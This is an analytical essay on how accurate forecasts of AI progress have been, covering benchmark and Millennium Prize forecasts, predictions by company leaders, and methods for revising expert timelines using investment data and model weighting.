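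The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it sooner. The group as a whole was about right on benchmarks and its median date for HLMI was 2030, but the post calls it naive to conclude from this that the world is on track for HLMI in 2030. The two camps disagreed about what the scores meant. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to replacing workers and so can expect both high scores and a late arrival.

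Similar caution applies to the AI Futures forecasters. Three of them appear by name in the results, ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. Those are high ranks, but only staff who agreed to be named are identified, and forecasting benchmarks well for a year does not test the later steps in their model.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts

The widest recorded miss concerns the Millennium Problems, the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that settles one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, by showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The institute has not yet accepted the solution, and Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

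| Who answered | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers in ESPAI, December 2024 | AI solves a long-unsolved problem such as a Millennium Problem | Median about 2054 |
| 17 users of Metaculus, on a question opened in October 2024 | An AI working alone solves one, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes it | Median December 2035; 26.5% before 2030 |
| LEAP's experts, August–September 2025 | AI solves one or gives substantial help | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
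| Todd | AI solves one | 7% by December 2027 |

The ESPAI figure comes from Todd, the second row from Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), and the LEAP figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Metaculus forecasters gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Problem to be solved, on a separate question posted by the user isinlor (2020).

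The ESPAI researchers' median forecast of 2054 was about 28 years too late. Someone with that median who thought the breakthrough equally likely in every year would have given it roughly a 4% chance of coming by September 2026. That is close to the 5% that leading human and AI forecasters gave in the summer of 2026, with only months to go. One such miss could be bad luck, but forecasts for FrontierMath and programming missed in the same direction during the same two years.

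The researchers' answers also seem inconsistent. In the same ESPAI round, the combined forecast for HLMI reached 50% in 2042, about 12 years before the median date for the mathematics problem. Both forecasts could be right, since a machine could match every human worker and still fail at a problem none of them has solved. But the gap suggests that people were picturing an ordinary worker when they answered about "every task" and a lone genius when they answered about mathematics.

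#### What LEAP will score

LEAP's forecasts are harder to score because the conditions for resolving them are so detailed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, explains the conditions for a question about Millennium Prize problems. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute recognizes the solution. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication. Five specialists must also agree that AI's part in the work was original, important and probably impossible without it. The one earlier prize, for the Poincaré conjecture, came seven years after the proof.

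A proof from September 2026 therefore can't qualify by the end of 2027. LEAP's question for that year will resolve as "no", even though AI did what most readers would think the question was about.

A Brier score can be applied to a distribution over dates by treating each date as a separate yes-or-no forecast and averaging the scores. Mayland gave a 2% chance of the event happening by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. This table compares his score with that of the median expert, who gave 10%, 20% and 60%, under three ways of deciding when the event happened.

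| When the event counts as having happened | Median expert | Mayland | 50% for every date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026, when AI solved it | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Clay recognises it between 2028 and 2030 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Clay recognises it in the 2030s | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the median expert scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 for 2027, (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 for 2030 and (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 for 2040, an average of 0.54. Someone with no opinion who answered 50% each time would have scored 0.25, which is much better because lower scores are better. In the last row, the same answers score very well. The rows differ only in the recorded date, not in the experts' skill.

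The first row is probably the fairest for most of the panel. Mayland worked out that under the literal rules the chance for 2027 was already almost zero in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute says many panellists with low forecasts made the same point. The median answer of 10% suggests that much of the panel was forecasting when AI would find a proof, not when a committee would recognise it.

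#### Why they were so far out

Panellists who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years and that some of the others had been open for more than a century. They also distinguished Olympiad questions, which a gifted student can answer in an afternoon with known methods, from problems that can take up a whole career. Todd made the same distinction and expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas.

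Panellists who gave high probabilities mostly pointed to a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Journalists later identified it as Navier–Stokes. His date was off by about two months, and he was wrong about which company would solve it. Mayland called Hassabis's statement the biggest influence on his forecast. Other panellists dismissed it as corporate talk and relied on the record of human mathematicians, which turned out to predict the outcome less well.

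A 28-year error about mathematics counts heavily against forecasts whose only argument is that humans have found something hard for a long time. But it doesn't mean that every date should move 28 years earlier. As some of LEAP's panellists argued, mathematics is unusually suited to AI because anyone can check whether a proof is right. Work such as reorganising a hospital can't be checked that way.

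### The people who expected more

Company leaders, by contrast, have predicted progress too early. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent public predictions, five of which had been settled by August 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 came true. The misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code.

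That is a poor score on a tiny sample, and the ledger selects predictions that drew attention. It also treats a forecast that comes true a year late the same as one that never does. Todd looks at how late the predictions were and concludes that anyone who read a leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

The two verdicts are compatible, but Todd's rule is generous. It lets a forecast take up to three times as long as stated, so "two years" can mean anything from two to six. The deadlines for the boldest claims have also not yet passed. Murphy and colleagues list Amodei's statement of January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and Musk's agreement that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. These are forecasts of something close to transformative AI, and a good record on coding forecasts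 is little evidence of their accuracy.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, is a more detailed case. It describes month by month how AI might automate its own development and then quickly far surpass human ability. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, and Todd therefore judges it one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. At that pace, an event that the scenario placed 24 months after publication would happen after 27 to 34 months.

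The speed measurement is not independent, because the scenario's writers made it themselves. They should also have expected some slippage, because the scenario described the path they thought most likely, which came sooner than their median dates. But the scenario underestimated revenue, putting the leading AI company at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

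### The quiet economy

Most forecasters, including Todd, also said that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by 2026, and Todd reports that they were right. This is the sceptics' best result, and economists who point to how slowly past technologies spread deserve credit for it.

A year without large visible economic effects from AI does little to separate gradualists from people who expect transformation in the early 2030s, because nearly everyone predicted it. If a gradualist gave a 97% chance that AI would have no such effect by the end of 2026, and someone who expects transformation gave 90%, the quiet year favours the gradualist by a ratio of 1.08. Todd expected the economy to "continue pretty much as normal for a while" even while he was arguing for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Growth around 2030 would separate the two views, but the 2025–29 forecasts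 from the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed can't be scored until those years are over.

By contrast, everyone underestimated the revenue of AI companies, including forecasters who were keen on AI. This revenue is an effect on the economy, though a small one so far.

### Forecasts of money and machines

Models that estimate arrival from computing power depend on forecasts of spending, so those forecasts need to be scored too. Cotra's 2020 model, the best known, was about right on the price of computation but forecast much too slow a rate of algorithmic progress, which is the main reason her first arrival date, 2052, now looks so late.

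Nobody can yet score her spending path properly, because the long period in which she forecast that the cost of the largest training run would double every two years began only after 2025, and companies seldom publish what a run costs. Early signs suggest her path was too low, since it implies growth of about 41% a year and the capital spending of the five largest companies has roughly doubled in 2026.

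LEAP's panellists forecast investment directly. Murphy and colleagues report a median of $260 billion for the world's private investment in AI by 2030, twice the 2024 figure, with a 25% chance of $400 billion or more. This series leaves out a lot of spending, including what listed companies spend on their own data centres. The five largest companies spent $381 billion on capital in 2025 alone, but comparing that figure with the forecast doesn't show that the panel missed the building boom, because a panellist who expected the boom couldn't have shown it in this answer.

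According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in late 2025 expected the total capacity of very large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. That is about nine gigawatts a year. At roughly $50 billion a gigawatt, the four biggest spenders could pay for a year's growth with about 60% of their 2026 budgets. The forecast therefore looks low if spending holds up, and about right if spending falls sharply after 2026.

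Some forecasts have also overestimated revenue. Todd's median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July.

### No score yet for economists against technologists

Nobody has published accuracy scores that show whether economists or technologists have forecast AI better. The XPT's scores compare experts in several subjects with superforecasters and the public. The 2025 survey drew mainly on young people working in AI. LEAP has both economists and computer scientists and could publish a comparison of their accuracy, but so far it has compared only their forecasts, which were very similar.

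Because the two groups' forecasts were so similar, scores on LEAP's questions might not show which group forecasts better. If economists and computer scientists gave nearly the same figure for FrontierMath, both were wrong by about the same amount. The groups' most important disagreement is about how very capable AI would affect economic growth, which no short-range question has tested. A useful test would ask both groups paired questions about what AI will be able to do by a certain date and how much firms will be using it by then, since someone might forecast one well and the other badly.

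### What a good or bad record is worth

The misses on AI look overwhelming when someone lists them, but many of them are the same miss. If a set of n questions all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.5, ten questions are worth 1.8, and a hundred are worth 1.98. Adding more benchmarks to a survey can't push the figure above two. To learn much more, an organiser would need questions that depend on other things, such as regulation, energy, or how quickly hospitals change their habits. A string of successes deserves the same discount. People who expected fast progress in 2024 had a good two years on almost every question, and would have had a bad two years on almost every question if progress had stalled.

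Short-range forecasting skill also may not carry over to long-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted XPT participants into quarters by their accuracy on the settled questions and compared the quarters' estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so the participants' records gave no reason to prefer one long-range view over another.

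This finding concerns catastrophes, not arrival dates, and with only 38 questions, mostly unrelated to AI, a modest link could have gone undetected. It is still a reason for caution about weighting panellists' forecasts for 2050 by their scores on forecasts for 2026. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already described how feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-range proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find.

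The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One of them, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, comes close to a direct test of arrival. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 and so would barely change the argument.

### Should a government use these numbers?

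The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that some forecasts about AI shouldn't guide policy, however good the forecasters' records are. They argue in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, republished in 2026) that a probability has no authority of its own, and that a government that restricts people based on one must be able to explain where it came from.

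Forecasters can justify a probability from past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. They can also deduce it from a reliable theory, which is part of how astronomers estimate the danger from asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor say that human extinction by AI has neither similar past cases nor such a theory. Forecasters can't learn from extinct animals or the industrial revolution whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. They have to rely on personal judgement, which may be no more than a guess expressed as a percentage.

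They limit the argument to extinction. Narayanan advises LEAP, co-wrote its founding paper, and considers the project extremely valuable. But much of the reasoning about extinction also applies to arrival dates. Davidson could find only 11 ambitious technologies to compare with AGI, and all of them succeeded. Models that start from computing power depend on a guess about how much of it transformative AI needs. No model of arrival dates has been checked against the actual date, because transformative AI has not arrived.

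Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive can be partly checked against events, unlike estimates of the chance of extinction. A forecaster can break the path to transformative AI into steps expected within a few years, such as the length of task an AI can finish, and publish how far off the forecasts were. Readers can then see that most panels have expected slower progress than occurred, and by how much.

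A government also can't avoid taking some view of when transformative AI will arrive. If it spends ten years training people for a job, or puts off writing rules until the 2030s, it is betting that AI won't have transformed the job or advanced too far for the rules by then. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation applies to that bet too. Their argument does rule out treating a survey's forecast of 2050 like an actuary's estimate, particularly when a policy is expensive and some people would bear much more of the cost than others.

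## Using investment data to revise an elicited distribution

Suppose a survey of experts gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, and a year later companies halve their spending on data centres. The 30% is now probably too high, but a forecaster can't estimate by how much without knowing how the arrival date depends on spending. The forecaster can ask the experts to forecast spending and use a model to turn that forecast into an arrival date, ask them for arrival dates under several spending paths, or average their distribution with a model's.

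### Asking the panel for the inputs

In this approach, the forecaster picks a model that turns computing power into an arrival date and asks the panel to give a range for each input, such as the growth of spending. The forecaster then runs the model thousands of times, drawing a value from each range on every run. The share of runs in which transformative AI has arrived by a given year is the probability of arrival by that year. Any input the panel did not forecast keeps the modeller's value.

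Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with forecasts from the XPT, the 2022 tournament, and Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which uses the scaling laws of language models to estimate how much computing power transformative AI needs. They used XPT forecasts to replace Epoch AI's values for the cost of the largest training run, the yearly growth in that cost, and the rate of algorithmic progress. They kept Epoch AI's computing requirement because the XPT had no question about it.

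| Source of the three inputs | Median year | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2036 | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| XPT experts | 2052 | 49% | 65% | 74% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2065 | 38% | 53% | 66% |

Lower estimates of spending growth delayed the date most, followed closely by lower estimates of algorithmic progress, while the starting cost had little effect. Epoch AI expected spending on the largest run to grow by 34–91% a year, which would raise it tenfold in about 4 to 8 years. Experts expected 6–20% growth and superforecasters 6–11%. A tenfold rise would take at least about 13 years at the experts' rates and 22 at the superforecasters'.

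The XPT's participants expected slow growth because, as their teams pointed out, training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, big technology companies were cutting costs, and the older trend would soon exceed any company's budget. But the median superforecaster expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and OpenAI had probably spent more than that on GPT-4 by the time the tournament closed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's largest run in 2024 cost about $400 million. So 2065 is a poor forecast to use today. But the method lets readers see where it went wrong, which is much harder when a panellist gives only a date.

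Hadshar also put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, which bases the requirement on the brain. The chance that a company could afford enough computing power by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%, again with the requirement unchanged.

The 2065 date is not the superforecasters' own view. When asked directly about transformative AI by 2070, superforecasters gave it 3.75% and experts 16%, whereas Epoch AI's model with their inputs gave 53% and 65%. Some of the gap comes from the definition, since the direct question required world output to grow by more than 15% in a year and the model does not. But the same people gave AGI only 13% and 25% by 2070, so most of them presumably rejected something in the model. Organisers who find a gap like this should ask panellists which step they reject.

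Superforecasters' direct answers were also inconsistent. They gave 15% growth a 3.75% chance by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100, and the probability by the later date cannot be lower.

The panel also has to forecast the quantity the model uses. The XPT's question about algorithms concerned the efficiency of image classifiers, which is only a rough guide to language models. The forecast of data centre capacity that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from LEAP's experts implies growth of about 17% a year from 2024 to 2030. Using that 17% as the growth rate for the cost of the largest training run would be a mistake, because the figure covers all very large data centres, whatever companies use them for. A better question would be what the most expensive training run of 2030 will cost.

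Updating only the spending input can also leave a larger error in another input. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra and Davidson assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%.

### Asking for dates under different spending paths

A panel that distrusts the model can give conditional forecasts instead. The organiser describes a few paths for spending that cover every possibility without overlapping, such as average growth above 20% a year until 2030, growth between zero and 20%, and a fall. Panellists say how likely each path is and how likely transformative AI would be on each. Then

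chance of arrival by year t = sum over the paths of (chance of the path × chance of arrival by t on that path).

All the figures in this example are invented.

| Spending | Weight at first | Weight after new data | Arrival by 2030 | Arrival by 2035 | Arrival by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing | 50% | 30% | 15% | 40% | 65% |
| Flattens | 35% | 40% | 8% | 20% | 45% |
| Falls | 15% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 30% |
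| **Total with the first weights** | | | 11% | 28.5% | 53% |
| **Total with the new weights** | | | 9% | 23% | 46.5% |

With the original weights, the total probability for 2035 is 0.5 × 40% + 0.35 × 20% + 0.15 × 10% = 28.5%. With the new weights, it is 0.3 × 40% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 23%. The median year moves from about 2049 to after 2050, although the forecast for each path is unchanged.

To justify the change in the weights, the data must be 3.3 times as likely if spending is going to fall as if it is going to keep growing, and 1.9 times as likely if it is going to flatten. AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026, but the largest companies raised their spending forecasts during the same weeks, so a forecaster who looked only at share prices would have moved the weights too far.

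As long as the three conditional answers in the table stand, news about spending cannot push the 2035 figure above 40% or below 10%. If the answers had been 25%, 23% and 22%, there would be little point in following capital spending.

The conditional answers may not hold, though, because the reason for a change in spending also matters. Lenders might lose patience while AI keeps improving, or companies might cut back because new models have stopped getting better. Arrival by 2035 is much less likely in the second case, and the panel's 10% is an average over both. Once the reason is known, the organiser should ask the panel again.

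Rapid progress attracts money, which explains part of the gap between 40% and 10%. A law that capped spending might therefore delay transformative AI by less than the table suggests.

### Mixing a panel's distribution with a model's

The simplest method is to take a weighted average. If the model's weight is w, then for each year

mixed probability = w × model's probability + (1 − w) × panel's probability.

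Suppose a cautious panel and a model based on fast-growing computing power forecast the same event. These figures are also invented.

| Weight on the model | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2050 | After 2100 or never | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 12% | 40% | 20% | 2063 |
| 25% | 9% | 24% | 52.5% | 15.5% | 2049 |
| 50% | 14.5% | 36% | 65% | 11% | 2043 |
| 75% | 20% | 48% | 77.5% | 6.5% | 2037 |
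| 100% | 25% | 60% | 90% | 2% | 2034 |

With a weight of only 25%, the model more than doubles the probability for 2030 and moves the median 14 years earlier, but more than three-quarters of the probability the panel gave to late arrival or "never" remains. A small weight on an aggressive model therefore matters more to a planner concerned with the next few years than to one concerned with the end of the century.

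The weight should also change with time. Suppose both sources start with a weight of 50% and 2030 ends without transformative AI. If the model's probability for that outcome was 75% and the panel's was 96%, the model's weight falls to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.96), or 44%.

Nobody has a good rule for choosing the first weight. Forecasters often adjust a model's output by judgement, which has much the same effect as weighting it. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead's version of the AI Futures Model estimated a 70% chance that an automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers, would arrive by January 2030, and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. According to the AI Futures Project, Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. This is roughly the same as giving the model a weight of 86–89% and assigning the rest to the possibility that the coder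 arrives after 2035.

### Counting the same news twice

The worst mistake is to revise a forecast for news it already includes. Suppose a panellist gives transformative AI a 14% chance of arriving by 2035, or odds of about 1 to 6. The panellist then learns of a spending boom and judges it twice as likely if transformative AI will arrive by 2035 as if it won't. The odds double to 1 to 3, so the panellist reports 25% in a survey. An analyst who then adjusts the survey for the boom doubles the odds again, to 2 to 3, and gets 40%.

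In late 2025, LEAP's panellists already expected data centre capacity to more than double by 2030, so only a departure from that path is a reason to revise their dates for transformative AI. An organiser can measure such departures only by asking for spending forecasts in the same survey as the dates.

A simple test is to ask, before the next spending figures come out, what the forecast will be if they are high, about as expected, or low. Take someone who says 28.5% today and gives these three results chances of 25%, 50% and 25%. If high figures would raise the forecast to 36% and figures in line with expectations would leave it at 28.5%, then low figures must reduce it to 21%, because the average has to equal today's forecast:

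0.25 × 36% + 0.5 × 28.5% + 0.25 × 21% = 28.5%.

An expert makes a mistake if they say that high investment figures would raise their forecast but low ones would leave it unchanged, or if they plan a large revision when the figures match their expectations. The organiser can later compare the actual revision with the planned one.

Forecasters are rarely asked in advance how new data should change their uncertainty, but a reader asked the AI Futures Project this about a year of data from 2026. The project replied that its forecasters would probably become slightly more confident if their forecast dates stayed the same or moved earlier, and might become less confident if the dates moved later, because the probability would be spread over more years. This commitment is useful, but it includes no numbers.

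Models can also share assumptions. Thomas Kwa's simple model for METR starts from the AI Futures Model, so averaging the two gives less information than averaging two independent models. The three methods that gave the AI Futures forecasters similar dates in August all use the same estimates of growth in computing power and the number of researchers. The forecasters also admit in a footnote that they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards parameters that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland chose some of his parameters after seeing results from a simplified model.

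Revenue and spending can also overlap. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August post argued that much of the AI revenue of 2026 comes from trial projects and supplier-financed computing deals. If so, a forecaster who treats a chip company's investment and an AI company's revenue as separate positive signals may be counting the same money twice.

### One team's revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026.

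| Revision | Main new evidence | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first revision | | Automated coder: late 2029 | Automated coder: early 2032 |
| First quarter | Longer tasks, new models | Automated coder: mid-2028 | Automated coder: mid-2030 |
| August | Programmers' speed-up, revenue | Automated coder: November 2027 | Automated coder: January 2030 |
| November | METR's study of Anthropic | AI that replaces human researchers: 2027 | AI that replaces human researchers: 2027 |

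The last row concerns a harder milestone. In August, Kokotajlo had given it even odds of arriving before 2029.

In the first quarter, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can do from 5.5 months to 4, according to the AI Futures Project. He also lowered the length of tasks that an automated coder must complete 80% of the time from three years to one. If task length starts at 1.5 hours and doubles at a constant rate, an automated coder would arrive in about five and a half years under the old figures and three and a half under the new ones. The faster doubling accounts for about 18 months of that difference and the easier requirement for six. Kokotajlo's forecast moved by less, partly because his model already assumes that doubling times get shorter.

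Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 influenced both changes. Its score was among the new data behind the faster doubling time, and Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because the system had impressed him. He may have been responding to qualities that the score doesn't measure, but if he was impressed mainly by the long tasks it could do, he counted the same evidence twice.

For August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes a model with only three parameters. If AI makes programmers u times as fast, the forecasters assume that u − 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current value of u at 2, its value for an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time of u − 1 at five months. So u − 1 must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would move the date to November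 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher he respects, thought the doubling time was longer.

The model's estimates of future computing power dated from December 2025, and Halstead had since come to expect more capital spending than they assumed. When the team updates those estimates, anyone who has already revised their own forecast to account for the higher spending should not revise it again for the same reason.

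In November, the forecasters used METR's findings to filter the model's simulated futures. METR's central estimate was that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, but it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They kept only the futures that matched the 1.7-fold estimate, and in those the median date for replacing human researchers was February 2027. Also requiring a match to an estimate for May 2026 gave a later date, because it implied slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

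Filtering is a sound way to use new evidence if the model is right and only its parameters were uncertain. When fewer than 4% of the futures pass the filter, the model may be wrong, in which case those that pass are a poor guide. The forecasters looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion. Treating 1.7 as exact also leaves out most of METR's own uncertainty.

Investment may account for more of the speed-up than they allowed. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR did not rule out growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for experiments. If that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, one model predicts that progress would be 1.24 times faster with no extra help from AI. Anthropic would have good reason to spend more on experiments once AI made its researchers more productive. The cause of the speed-up affects the arrival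 date, because progress that depends on rising spending slows when the spending does, but AI doing research may keep accelerating progress.

Tadepalli also doubts Anthropic researchers' reports of their own productivity. In informal polls, they said AI had made them up to 12 times as fast. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the newest AI instead of an older model, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3. Tadepalli thinks the true figure is above 1.3 but far below seven.

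Two other critics disagree about whether the November revisions were too large or too late. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up six weeks before METR's report. Anyone who had taken that estimate seriously only had to update from 1.5 to about 2. He thinks many people were belatedly correcting an earlier failure to update.

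The LEAP panel's forecasts changed much less. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters in mid-2025, and again in spring 2026, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on the ten-level Technological Richter Scale. In the second survey, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier rating, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

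Some of this stability comes from the scale. One point separates a "technology of the decade" from a "technology of the century", so a panellist could become far more impressed by AI and still count as stable. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. The forecast horizon matters too, because a few months of faster coding should move a forecast for 2027 much more than one for 2040.

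A panellist who had foreseen the year's progress would be right to leave their forecast unchanged, but LEAP's experts had underestimated that progress on nearly every measure scored so far, so many of them probably revised their forecasts too little. The AI Futures forecasters may have the opposite problem. Their dates moved earlier three times in a row, which would happen by luck about one time in eight if each revision were equally likely to go either way. LEAP first asked its panel the AGI question in the spring survey, so nobody can yet measure how far the experts' arrival dates have moved since.
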